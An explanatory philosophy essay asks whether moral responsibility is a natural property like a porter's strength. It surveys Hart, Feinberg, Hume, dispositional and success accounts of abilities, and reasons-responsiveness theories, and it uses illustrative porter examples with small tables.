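# Can moral responsibility be a natural property in the way that physical abilities are?

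## What the question asks

A person is morally responsible for an action when others may properly hold them to account for it, usually by praise or blame. Most people assume that ordinary adults can be responsible for what they do, and that dogs, babies and storms cannot. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes adults different in this way, and about what sort of fact that difference is.

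A hotel porter's ability to lift 100 kg is a fact about the porter's muscles, bones and nerves. It doesn't depend on anyone's approval or on a certificate from the hotel, and it can be tested with a barbell. Most of us would also say that the porter is a responsible agent, someone a guest could sensibly blame for stealing from a suitcase. The question is whether this is the same sort of fact, a fact about what the porter can do. Naturalists about responsibility think it is, or nearly so. Their opponents suspect that it is a moral verdict presented as a description.

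### Four things called responsibility

The question is difficult partly because "responsibility" has several senses. In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of them with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia article *Responsibility* also uses. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, but he drank every night of the voyage and lost the ship. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible for the loss. The doctors thought he was responsible for his actions, and the courts held him criminally and civilly responsible for the results of his negligence.

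The captain's duty to his passengers is *role responsibility*, which came with his job whether he was drunk or sober. When he held the storms responsible, he meant *causal responsibility*, which doesn't require a mind. The courts' verdicts concern *liability responsibility*, which means being properly open to punishment, a claim for damages or, outside the law, blame. The doctors were talking about *capacity responsibility*, which means having the mental abilities that make it reasonable to hold a person to account.

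Of Hart's four senses of responsibility, capacity most resembles a physical ability such as lifting. Causal responsibility is a natural fact if anything is, but it is far too common to be moral responsibility, since a toddler can cause a fire. An employer can assign role responsibility, and the definition of liability already contains the normative word "properly". Capacity, in Hart's account, consists of being able to understand what law or morality requires, reach a decision about it, and keep to that decision. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces back to Aristotle the idea that people answer for their actions because they can grasp the considerations that bear on them and can direct their own behaviour. Hart also pointed out that this capacity can be weakened without being absent, which is why it makes sense to speak of "diminished" responsibility. Strength can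 be weakened in the same way, so a porter with influenza may still lift 60 kg, though less than usual.

Not everyone agreed that capacity responsibility is a psychological fact. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, contrasts Hart's view with that of Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who was working on the same vocabulary at about the same time. Feinberg compared the responsible person to an official with the power to conduct marriages. A police chief can recite the whole ceremony without marrying anyone, because the rules give the words no effect when a police chief says them. Similarly, in Feinberg's view, dogs and infants can kill but cannot commit murder, because the rules do not let their killings count as murder. Being a responsible agent might therefore be like the porter's ability to lift a trunk, or like the official's ability to marry a couple, which exists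 only because some norm confers it.

Gardner has a good argument against the marriage model. If a norm confers responsibility, a different norm could confer it on babies and withhold it from everyone else. The natural reply is that norms cannot guide babies, so no rule could make them responsible, and a law that treated them as responsible would only create a fiction. But this reply makes sense only if responsibility is, at bottom, an ability that one needs before any norm can apply, and Feinberg's analysis does not allow for such an ability.

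This mostly supports Hart, but Gardner thinks Hart was wrong to treat the ability as a bare psychological fact to which morality later attaches some importance. For Gardner, it is the ability to explain oneself by giving reasons, and it matters without any outside norm. Anyone who asks "why should I use reasons?" is asking for a reason and so is already using them. This seems to show that a reasoning creature cannot stand back from reasons and ask whether to use them, but it doesn't establish that anyone may blame the creature for reasoning badly. Gardner distinguishes the ability from what he calls "consequential responsibility", which concerns who must bear the consequences of a wrong.

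### Being a responsible agent and being to blame

The distinction between *responsible agency* and *blameworthiness* runs through the whole subject. Responsible agency is the general ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which makes someone a fit candidate for praise and blame. Blameworthiness is being properly open to blame for a particular act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes much the same distinction, and separates both concepts from the duties of a role and from the virtue we mean when we call somebody "a responsible person".

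A responsible agent can do harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The switch-flipper caused the explosion and has all the usual mental powers, yet blame seems out of place. Gardner has a cruder case. One man hits another, who falls and knocks over a third. The man in the middle is a perfectly good responsible agent in general, but as far as the fall goes he might as well have been a fridge. (Unless, Gardner adds, there was something he might have done on the way down, such as shouting a warning. Then we can ask him why he didn't.)

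To be blameworthy, a responsible agent must also have done something wrong, with some control over the act and usually some knowledge of what they were doing. Hart noticed that even "morally responsible for that act" falls short of "blameworthy for it", because it covers only some of the conditions, mainly the psychological ones, and takes the rest as given. People can easily slip from showing that someone is a responsible agent to assuming that they deserve blame or punishment. Much of the argument for and against naturalism depends on whether anything justifies that step.

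### What "natural" and "physical" mean

A *natural property* is a property that the sciences, including psychology and social science, can describe and use in explanations. This definition is usable, but any definition of the term is open to dispute. The 2018 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* says that philosophers are often at a loss when asked what makes a property natural, and reports one proposal that natural properties are those with causal or explanatory power. G. E. Moore, who made "non-natural" a technical term by applying it to goodness, later conceded that his early attempts to explain it had failed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*. The contrast that remains is roughly that non-naturalists take moral philosophy to be independent of the natural sciences and naturalists do not.

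The explanatory proposal at least provides a way to test responsible agency. Suppose the porter finds a guest's wallet and hands it in. If the best explanation is that the porter saw that the guest would struggle without it, and acted on that, then an ability to recognise and act on reasons helps explain the wallet's return, much as strength helps explain how the trunk got upstairs.

The word "physical" also needs care. Fundamental physics describes particles and fields and has no term for strength or digestion. Digestion is still real and still depends on the body. It is a high-level property, something a whole organism does through many smaller processes. Comparing responsible agency with a physical ability means comparing it with properties at this level, so its absence from physics is no objection. Responsible agency may also depend on other people, but that matters little to the comparison.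 Fluency in Portuguese depends on a community of speakers, past or present, and is still a fact about the individual speaker that a linguist can test.

Being natural is also different from being independent of people's attitudes, although the porter's strength is both. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Naturalism* lists separately the claim that there are moral facts independent of anyone's stance and the claim that moral properties are natural. Social scientists can study the price of a house, for example, even though it depends on what people want. Someone could therefore show that responsibility is natural without settling whether it would survive a change in our attitudes.

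### Determinism, compatibilism and scepticism

*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the state of the world before we were born and the laws of nature allowed only one present, which included the theft from the suitcase. This raises a worry about responsibility. In Peter van Inwagen's well-known version, the Consequence Argument, our acts are consequences of the laws and the remote past, neither of which is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. Few people have the same worry about strength. A porter who spends the afternoon asleep can still lift 100 kg, even if determinism is true. Anyone who thinks that determinism removes the ability to act on moral reasons but not the ability to lift trunks has to explain what is special about the first.

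*Compatibilism* is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. The Stoic Chrysippus held a version of it, and so did Thomas Hobbes. Its central idea is that a choice can have causes without being compelled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the twentieth-century philosopher Moritz Schlick defined freedom as the opposite of compulsion, so a man is unfree when someone locks him up or points a gun at him. But compulsion can also come from inside. People who act on an overwhelming craving, or on desires that an indoctrinator planted, do what they choose, yet we hesitate to call them responsible. Later compatibilists have mostly tried to say what such people lack.

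*Scepticism about responsibility* is the view that nobody is morally responsible, at least in the sense that would justify blame as ordinarily understood. *Responsibility Naturalized* (Russell 2002) describes two ways to reach this view. A sceptic may argue that the concept is incoherent, so nothing could satisfy it, or accept that the concept is clear and argue that human beings happen to lack the powers it requires. Many sceptics are more moderate in practice than this sounds. Derk Pereboom, one of the best known, rejects blame based on desert but would keep some blaming practices because they protect victims, repair relationships and help to form people's characters. Forming character is a sensible aim with a person but not with a storm, so a sceptic like Pereboom can agree with the naturalist that the porter has abilities the storm lacks, and disagree only about what follows.

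### Hume's proposal

The naturalist approach descends from David Hume, who set it out in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and again, with changes, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He started with causation. However often we watch one billiard ball strike another, we find only that one kind of event regularly comes before another, and that we come to expect the second when we see the first. By "necessity" Hume meant no more than this. In the *Enquiry*, he then argued that human conduct shows the same two features. A prisoner planning an escape counts on the gaoler's obstinacy just as he counts on the strength of the walls, and would rather work on the walls. Hume defined liberty as only the power to act or not act as one chooses, which everyone has who is not "a prisoner and in chains". On these definitions, necessity and liberty do not conflict.

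Hume went further and claimed that responsibility *needs* necessity. In *The same subject continu'd*, a section of the *Treatise*, he observed that actions are over in a moment. Unless an action came from something lasting in a person's character, the person would be as innocent as a newborn, however horrible the action was. This explains why we blame people less for what they do hastily than for what they plan, since we learn less about them from hasty acts, and why we stop blaming people who have truly reformed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* points out a difficulty with this view. If causes and effects merely go together regularly, with nothing joining them, it is not obvious that a character which regularly precedes an action connects the person to it any better than chance would.

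Hume is a naturalist about responsibility more because of the role he gave to feeling than because of the definitions. He thought that to hold someone responsible is to feel approval or disapproval towards them on account of their qualities of mind. Humans naturally have these feelings in response to certain characters, and no philosophical theory will stop them. A man who has been robbed is no less vexed when he hears that all is well with the universe as a whole. Russell describes Hume's method as starting from the fact of responsibility, the attitudes and practices as we find them, whereas other philosophers start from the concept and then look for something that fits it. Hume's method allows criticism of the practices, but the criticism has to start from inside them. P. F. Strawson took up the same approach in 1962.

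Hume discussed the comparison with bodily abilities in *Of natural abilities*. The usual view in his day was that wit and intelligence, like physical strength, are useful gifts with no moral merit, because nobody chooses them. Hume replied that people hardly choose courage or a bad temper either, and that we admire or dislike people for all these traits. The one difference he allowed was that praise, blame, reward and punishment can change how justly people act, while punishing someone for being stupid is nearly useless. Critics such as Thomas Reid thought this undermined his position, since a virtue that nobody chose would be a matter of luck, like good looks. Hume held that we can tell virtue from vice without asking how a person came by it.

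Russell, who is broadly on Hume's side, acknowledges that Hume describes the people who blame in great detail but doesn't explain what qualifies anyone to be blamed. Small children and animals often act as they choose, and small children have pleasant and unpleasant qualities of mind, so by Hume's tests the children should be fully accountable. Hume could say only that it is an ultimate fact about us that we don't feel moral sentiments towards animals. Russell adds capacities such as language, self-criticism and the ability to reflect on one's desires and change them, none of which requires an exemption from the laws of nature.

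### The claim in three steps

With that repair, the naturalist claim about the porter comes to this:

1. There is such an ability. Some creatures can recognise moral reasons and act on them, others cannot, and no rule or decision of ours makes the difference.
2. The ability is natural. The sciences can describe it and use it in explanations, as they do with strength and digestion.
3. Having the ability, and using it or failing to use it on a given occasion, settles who may be blamed.

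People object to the comparison with physical abilities at different points. Feinberg would have rejected it from the start, because he thought responsible agency was a standing that norms confer. Someone who accepts that the ability exists may still doubt that science can describe it, because the description mentions *moral* reasons, and a psychologist may not be able to identify those without taking a moral view. Pereboom can accept that the ability exists and is natural while denying that it settles anything about who deserves blame. The comparison with lifting does not help much here, because the porter's ability to carry the trunk does not settle whether the porter ought to carry it, or what a guest may do if the porter refuses.

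## What kind of property a physical ability is

The porter's strength has so far served as the clear case and responsible agency as the doubtful one, but strength is itself hard to describe. A porter who is asleep and not moving still has it. A doctor could examine the porter's body, but the ability concerns what that body *would* do, which nobody can observe by looking at it.

The Megarians, a school of ancient Greek philosophers, avoided this difficulty by denying that anyone has an ability they aren't using. In their view, someone who isn't building can't build. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* quotes Aristotle's reply that the absurd consequences of this are not hard to see. Builders would lose the ability to build whenever they stopped work and regain it when they started again. So an ability must depend partly on what happens in situations other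 than the actual one, and the problem is to say which situations matter and what has to happen in them.

### What would happen if one tried

The simplest proposal is the *conditional analysis*, on which S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. Hume's definition of liberty suggests something like it, and G. E. Moore's version of 1912 started the modern discussion. Compatibilists like it because it can be true that someone would have acted differently if they had tried, even if everything they did had sufficient causes. The analysis also fits most everyday cases. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that anyone who rejects it has to explain why it is so nearly right.

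The view that having an ability means you would succeed if you tried can go wrong in either direction. A good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses. She surely had the ability to sink it, but it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, because she did try. A defender could say that she had the *general* ability to sink such putts and lacked only the *specific* ability to sink this one on that occasion. Vetter and Jaster (2017) point out in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that, on this reply, if you reach for a coin and it slips through your fingers, you were unable to pick it up.

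In the opposite kind of case, the conditional is true and the ability is missing. Keith Lehrer's example from 1968 is about someone with a bowl of sweets that includes some small red sugar balls. This person has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If the person chose to take a red sweet, they would take it, since there is nothing wrong with their hand. But they cannot bring themselves to choose one, and so they cannot take one. Another standard example is Betty, who is in a coma. To try to raise her arm she would have to be awake, and if she were awake her arm would go up. The conditional is therefore true of Betty, who can't move. (The sleeping porter passes the test for the same bad reason.)

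We could add that S must also be *able* to try. But then the definition of ability contains the word "able", and we need another account of what that means.

The red sweets example is more relevant to responsibility than the missed putt, because cravings and compulsions also affect what people can choose while leaving their limbs unimpaired.

### Masks and finks

Fragility is a *disposition*, a property that a thing has because of what it would do in certain conditions. A simple conditional analysis fails for fragility, as it does for ability. It is not true that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if something struck it.

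A crystal glass filled with packing foam doesn't break when knocked, but it is as fragile as ever. Philosophers call the foam a *mask* because it keeps the glass from showing a disposition it still has. A *fink* instead removes the disposition at the moment of testing. The textbook example is a glass that would turn to steel just before anything struck it. A more realistic one is a live wire with a safety device that cuts the current as soon as anyone touches it. The reverse device would make a dead wire live when someone touches it. A concrete block wired to explosives would break if struck, though nobody would call it fragile.

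Vetter and Jaster argue that fragility depends mainly on a thing's stable internal make-up, while the truth of the conditional depends on everything around the thing, including foam and explosives. Abilities seem to follow the same pattern. Being drunk or standing in a rocking boat masks the ability to do a handstand, and a gust of wind can mask the golfer's ability to putt. Lehrer's person resembles the dead wire with the reverse device, because any change that enabled them to choose a red sweet would also give them the ability to take one.

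### Abilities as dispositions

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have used this parallel to revive the old idea. If conditional analyses fail for dispositions generally, their failure for abilities may not be due to anything special about abilities. So perhaps the ability to do A is the disposition to do A when one tries. Smith and Vihvelin still build their accounts around conditionals, though more complicated ones, whereas Fara does without them. On Fara's account, someone is able to do A in certain circumstances if and only if they have the disposition to do A when they try to in those circumstances.

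Vihvelin's 2013 version, which Clarke sets out and criticizes in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, is more elaborate. It begins with an intrinsic property of the agent, meaning one that doesn't depend on the surroundings, such as the state of the porter's muscles and nerves. Vihvelin then considers hypothetical fair tests in which the porter tries to lift the weight and keeps that property for as long as the lift takes. The porter has the ability if, in a suitable proportion of these tests, the attempt and the property together cause the lift, with nothing more needed from the porter. Finks are ruled out because the porter keeps the property, and masks are ruled out because the test is fair. The golfer can miss now and then and still have the ability, because success is required only in a suitable proportion of tests.

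Vihvelin says a person has a *narrow* ability when they have the skill and their mind and body are in a condition to use it. A pianist under anaesthetic has the skill but not the narrow ability. A *wide* ability also requires suitable surroundings, so a pianist whose only piano is behind a locked door has the narrow ability to play but not the wide one.

Clarke objects that a fair test is one in which nothing masks the ability, so we need to know what the ability is before we can recognise a fair test of it. Vihvelin's formula could still be true, but it would not explain ability in other terms. Clarke also gives a case that seems to make the formula false. The nerves that control Sam's arm are loosely connected and would disconnect the moment Sam tried to raise it, so Sam can't raise it. But the nerves are connected now, and if Sam tried and they stayed connected, the arm would go up, so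 Vihvelin's formula implies that Sam has the ability. The condition that deals with finks causes this problem, because it also applies when the fink is part of the person's own body.

Lehrer's red sweets are still a problem too. Fara answers such cases by saying that nothing has a disposition to respond to a stimulus it cannot receive. On this view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped, and Betty, who cannot try, is not disposed to raise her arm when she tries. Vetter and Jaster report Clarke's reply that salt would then stop being soluble if we sealed it in an unbreakable container. Vihvelin's answer is better. On her account, Lehrer's person lacks the ability to choose a red sweet for a reason, because their will is paralysed, but their hand is not, so they keep the ability to take a red sweet as a result of choosing it.

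Clarke objects that, on that description, it still isn't *up to* this person whether they take a red sweet, though the description is sensible and might satisfy a physiologist. It isn't up to a vase whether it breaks, either. That depends on what hits it and how hard, and adding chance would not make it any more up to the vase. If abilities work like fragility, something else has to explain how using them is ever up to us. This objection is much more serious for a theory of responsibility than for a theory of lifting, because we can describe the porter's strength fully without deciding whether it is up to the porter, in any deep sense, when to use it.

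Vetter and Jaster think that the coma cases show a real difference between abilities and dispositions. Suppose that Betty's coma stops her from having any thoughts but leaves intact all the mechanisms that would lead from one thought to the next. She has every disposition relevant to adding 279 and 315 in her head, but in an important sense she can't do it. An agent with an ability must be able to start the process, whereas a disposition can exist even if nothing ever triggers it.

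Trying is also an odd trigger for some abilities. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, mentions scratching one's nose while thinking about something else, which takes coordination but no attempt. A cyclist who nearly falls on a wet road makes small corrections that she couldn't make on request. A fine poet may try for days to write a poem without success, then think of it while doing the dishes. In other cases, trying is the right trigger but seldom works. Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, as Vetter and Jaster note, though he nearly always failed when he tried, whereas a glass that broke that rarely when struck would not be fragile.

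Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, finds an ambiguity in Fara's phrase "in those circumstances". Suppose Sally sings well but freezes whenever her aunt is present. Even with her aunt in the room, Sally has what Whittle calls the *global* ability to sing, because she succeeds across a good range of situations, but she lacks the *local* ability to sing with her aunt present. Someone can also have a local ability without the global one. For example, a person who fails at almost every five-foot jump might clear the bar reliably in one peculiar set of conditions. Whittle argues that dispositional accounts capture global abilities, and that blame often depends on local ones. Suppose Ben is an excellent swimmer, but someone has tied him to a chair, and he watches a child drown. He still has the global ability to swim, but it has no bearing on whether we may blame him. If Whittle is right,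 a global ability could make someone a responsible agent, but blaming them for a particular act or omission would require us to look at what they could do at the time.

### Counting successes

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, keeps the link between intention and action but drops both the single conditional and the disposition. On this *success view*, someone has the ability to do A if and only if, among the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do A, they do it in a high enough proportion. A darts player can hit the bull's eye if enough of the relevant possible intentions to hit it end with a dart in the bull. Jaster calls this proportion the *modal success rate*:

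modal success rate = (relevant situations in which one intends A and does it) ÷ (relevant situations in which one intends A)

The modal success rate differs from a track record, which counts only actual attempts. The track record is evidence for that rate, much as a sample is evidence about a population.

Which situations are relevant depends on what we hold fixed. For a general ability, we hold fixed the agent's stable features, most of them internal, and let everything else vary. For a specific ability, we also hold fixed some or all of the present circumstances. Suppose Fred has trained in handstands for years but has a broken arm. His success rate is high if we let the condition of his arm vary and very low if we hold it fixed, so he has the general ability but lacks the specific one. If we hold everything fixed and determinism is true, only the actual situation is left, and the rate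 must be either 0 or 1. Jaster thinks we rarely mean anything so strict. We say that a vegetarian could have eaten the meat, which makes sense only if we let the vegetarian's motives vary.

Jaster's definition handles the coma better. If we hold the coma fixed, there are no situations in which Betty intends to raise her arm, so her success rate is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined and therefore not high enough. The definition thus already implies that one must be able to try. Lehrer's person likewise lacks the ability to take the sweet if we hold the aversion fixed. If we let it vary, they can take the sweet in Vihvelin's sense. Bolt can still count as able to set a world record, because a very low success rate can be high enough for that. For actions like the cyclist's corrections, Jaster allows the relevant intention to be a different one, such as an intention to stay upright.

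The view is harder for a naturalist to accept where it lets general abilities depend on the world outside the agent. Jaster says that the stable features are only *mostly* internal because some general abilities, such as the ability to baptise, depend on social practices. Feinberg's official, who can marry a couple only because the rules allow it, would therefore also count as having a general ability. So calling responsible agency an ability does not show that it is more like a physical ability, such as lifting a trunk, than like one that depends on social rules, such as conducting a wedding.

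The other difficulty is that an agent may succeed in infinitely many possible situations and fail in infinitely many others, and then counting them doesn't give a proportion. We need a *measure*, a rule for how much each group of situations contributes to the total. Clarke raises this problem against Vihvelin, who also relies on proportions. There are several ways to define a measure, and someone has to choose one.

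### A hundred lifts

Suppose the porter takes up weightlifting, and a trainer wants to know whether the porter can lift 100 kg. Over several months the trainer runs 100 trials, varying the time of day, the porter's sleep and meals, the temperature of the gym and the grip of the bar. The porter tries every time and succeeds in 93. Then the trainer ties the porter's wrists behind their back and asks for 20 more attempts, all of which fail.

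The 93 successes are a track record. If the trials were a random sample of the relevant situations, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the modal success rate between about 86% and 97%, which is high enough for a general ability by most ordinary standards. The rope masks this ability but doesn't remove it, because the lifter's muscles and technique are unchanged. But if we hold the rope fixed, the success rate is zero, so the lifter lacks the specific ability to lift the bar now. "The lifter can lift 100 kg" and "the lifter can't lift 100 kg" may therefore both be true at the same moment, because the first describes the general ability and the second describes the specific one.

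The seven failures are harder to classify. Suppose the bar was greasy in one of them. If we hold fixed every detail of that morning, the lifter couldn't lift the bar, but if we hold fixed only the grease, perhaps the lifter would succeed six times in ten. It is hard to see what further fact could make one of these the true specific ability.

Measuring degrees of ability involves another choice, namely how much weight to give reliability and achievement. Jaster defines reliability (R) as how often one succeeds and achievement (A) as how well one performs, and offers the toy formula *mR + nA* for combining them, where *m* and *n* are the weights. Suppose that our lifter's 93 successes score 0.6 each for form, while a rival succeeds only 80 times in 100 but scores 0.9 each time. Failures score nothing, so average achievement over all 100 trials is 0.558 for our lifter and 0.72 for the rival.

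| | Reliability | Achievement | Reliability only (*m* = 1, *n* = 0) | Equal weights (*m* = *n* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our lifter | 0.93 | 0.558 | 0.93 | 0.744 |
| The rival | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Our lifter is better if only reliability matters, and the rival is slightly better if form matters just as much. Each lifter's strength and skill are the same in both columns.

The trainer also chose the range of trials and the pass mark. If the main test had also included 100 attempts with tied wrists, the same lifter would have scored 93 out of 200, or 46.5%. The original result would satisfy a hotel that needs 90%, but not a rescue service that insists on 95%. Whittle similarly notes that what counts as being able to run fast in a playground would not count at the Olympics.

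Strength is still a matter of fact. The trainer chose the trials but not the result of 93, which the lifter's muscles and training would help to explain. Some ranges of situations are also more useful to test than others. Tied wrists are rare and defeat strong and weak lifters alike, so a test full of them would be a poor guide to who should carry the trunk. But ability is more relative than a property such as height. People may disagree about how tall is "tall", but they agree that someone measures 180 cm. With ability, the choice of situations affects the measurement as well as the cut-off.

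### What the comparison offers

If responsible agency is like a physical ability, people keep it while they sleep and while they do things of no moral interest. It comes in degrees, as Hart thought capacity responsibility did, and facts about brains and upbringing should help explain why some people have more of it than others. These points favor the naturalist. But any yes-or-no judgment about whether someone has it also depends on which situations we count and how much success we require. This causes little trouble for lifting, because the trainer can publish all the results and let the hotel and the rescue service apply their own standards. A person facing blame, however, may want to know who set the standard and why.

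The comparison is also weaker for recognising reasons than for acting on them. Lifting begins with an intention to lift, but a person usually notices that a guest will struggle without their wallet without having intended to notice anything. Vetter and Jaster make the same point about understanding French, which a person may do while trying not to overhear a conversation. For abilities of this kind, Jaster replaces the intention with whatever trigger makes the response count as a success, and accepts that "success" is then partly normative. A lifter succeeds if the bar goes up, which anyone watching can see. It is less obvious what would count as success in recognising a moral reason, or who could check.

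## The ability to recognise and act on moral reasons

A reason is a consideration for or against an action, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. If a porter finds a guest's wallet, the guest's need for it is a reason to hand it in. Many philosophers think that the ability to respond to such reasons, which they call *reasons-responsiveness*, makes someone a responsible agent. It combines *receptivity*, a disposition to notice reasons, with *reactivity*, a disposition to act on the reasons one has noticed. A porter who never realises that the guest will miss the wallet is lacking in receptivity. A porter who realises this but keeps the wallet may be lacking in reactivity, or may be able to act on the reason and choose not to, and it is hard to say what distinguishes the two cases.

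### Fischer and Ravizza's conditions

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the best-known version of the theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They start from the process that actually produced the act, which they call its *mechanism*. Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism, and stimulation by an electrode in the brain would be another. To test a mechanism, we hold it fixed, imagine circumstances in which there is sufficient reason to act differently, and ask what the person would do. A person has the control that responsibility for an act requires if the mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons, is at least weakly reactive to them, and is the person's own.

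For Fischer and Ravizza, regular receptivity requires a person to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that would make sense to an outsider who knew the person's values and beliefs. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) gives the example of Eric, who thinks that a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but doesn't think the same of $1,001 or $5,000. Eric isn't regularly receptive, because he has noticed a reason without understanding it.

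Weak reactivity is much easier to satisfy. It requires only one possible scenario in which the mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and that reason needn't be moral. A porter who sees why stealing is wrong, but would stop only if a police officer walked in, meets this condition. Fischer and Ravizza could hardly have required a reaction to every sufficient reason. Every wrongdoer has failed to react to at least one, so nobody would ever be responsible for doing wrong.

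The ownership condition is more contentious, as Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which includes seeing themselves as fair targets for what P. F. Strawson called *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. Alfred Mele objected with the example of Phil, a philosopher who decides that moral responsibility is a useful myth. Phil no longer sees himself as a fair target for these attitudes, but he still cares about other people and acts accordingly. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Phil is not responsible and compare him to a sailor who knows that the rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where the boat goes. This comparison seems strained, because Phil can still control his actions, while the sailor can't steer the boat.

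Ownership also has no counterpart in lifting. Porters who wrongly believe that they are weak can still lift 100 kg, and they would be just as strong if a surgeon had given them their muscles overnight. Michael Bratman imagined a neurosurgeon giving him, without his consent, a set of desires that responds well to reasons. He thought that the surgeon had behaved badly but might still have produced a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza disagree, because their theory requires that a person has already gone through a process of taking responsibility. Anyone who wants responsible agency to resemble strength as closely as possible should probably side with Bratman.

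### Ascribing the ability to the person

Other philosophers ascribe the ability to the whole person instead of a mechanism. In *Freedom within Reason* (1990), Susan Wolf described it as the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. She thought that praise and blame require different capacities, although most philosophers assume they require the same ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who do the right thing for the right reasons have shown that they have the ability, even if they could not have done anything else. But to blame wrongdoers, we have to suppose that they could have done right. Lifting is similar in that a porter who gets a trunk upstairs has shown that they can lift it, whether or not they could have failed.

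In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace defines *powers of reflective self-control* as the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to regulate one's behaviour by them. He argues that moral responsibility requires these powers because it would be unfair to hold people to moral demands if they lacked the general powers needed to comply. A wrongdoer who had these powers but did not use them has no excuse.

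Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, agree with much of this, but they disagree with Wallace, who held that we can't say when people are responsible without mentioning attitudes such as resentment. For Brink and Nelkin, resentment is only evidence that someone is responsible, much as a creaking floor is evidence that a trunk is heavy. They also prefer to ascribe the ability to the person rather than to one of the person's mechanisms, because they think we excuse people for what they themselves could not do, even if one of their mechanisms could have done it.

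Brink and Nelkin call this ability *normative competence* and divide it into a cognitive capacity to tell right from wrong and a volitional capacity to act on that knowledge. They base this partly on criminal law. The M'Naghten rule, from an English case of 1843, excuses defendants who could not tell right from wrong. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a 1962 guide for legislators, also excuses people who lack substantial capacity to obey the law because of mental illness. Brink and Nelkin think the Code is better on this point because severe depression or a phobia can make it very hard for people to act on their moral judgment even when that judgment is intact.

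A competent person may still lack a decent chance to use their competence. Suppose that robbers threaten to hurt the porter's child unless the porter drives the getaway car. The porter's mental powers are intact, but most of us would excuse the driving at least in part. The porter lacks what Brink and Nelkin call *situational control*. In their view, competence and situational control both matter because blame is appropriate only for people who had a *fair opportunity* to avoid doing wrong. The two may also interact. Adolescents are generally worse than adults at resisting pressure from friends, so the same pressure might excuse a teenager but not an adult.

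Not everyone finds the idea of fair opportunity helpful. *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023) questions whether it adds anything to competence and situational control. In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) argues that Brink's later version of the principle can't account for people who don't know that what they are doing is wrong. The main difficulty for the comparison with lifting is the word "fair". The Model Penal Code excuses people who gave in to a threat that a person "of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. Even if we could measure how much pressure someone can withstand, as we measure how much they can lift, the measurement would not show how much they *ought* to withstand.

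### Three porters and ten temptations

Brink and Nelkin think that responsiveness comes in degrees and that responsibility requires a moderate amount. A moderately responsive person *regularly* recognises sufficient reasons and acts on them. Brink and Nelkin leave "regularly" vague on purpose, but it would be useful to know what one would measure to make it precise.

Suppose that a hotel observes its porters in ten situations. In each there is sufficient reason to refrain from something tempting, such as reading a guest's letters. Iris notices the reason in eight of the situations and acts on it in six. Marek notices nine and acts on two. We can then define:

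receptivity = reasons noticed ÷ sufficient reasons present

reactivity = reasons acted on ÷ reasons noticed

overall responsiveness = receptivity × reactivity

A third porter, Tove, notices only six of the reasons but acts on all six.

| | Notices | Acts on | Receptivity | Reactivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 8 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Marek | 9 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
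| Tove | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If Marek's noticing follows a sensible pattern, he easily passes Fischer and Ravizza's tests for responsiveness, because he notices almost everything and reacts at least once. He could have acted on none of the nine and still passed, because the one reaction they require can occur in a merely possible scenario. Brink and Nelkin would probably not count acting on two of the nine as reacting "regularly".

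Iris and Tove have the same overall score but different faults. Tove does the right thing whenever she sees it, and might do better after a morning's training. Iris missed two reasons and ignored two more she had noticed. We would normally blame her more for ignoring a reason than for missing one, but the overall score of 0.6 doesn't distinguish the two. The receptivity scores also leave out the pattern that Fischer and Ravizza care about. A porter who thought it wrong to take £50 from a guest but saw nothing wrong with taking £51 could also score 0.8.

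Marek's score is harder to interpret. He may be unable to act on the reasons he notices, or he may be able to but not care about them. Brink and Nelkin insist that responsibility depends on having the capacities, not on using them well, but the hotel has recorded only what its porters did. If we treated these scores as degrees of responsibility, callous people would be among the least responsible. One remedy, borrowed from the success view of abilities, is to count only the occasions on which Marek *tries* to do what the reason favours. That would help if he is callous, but if he is severely depressed, he may be unable to try.

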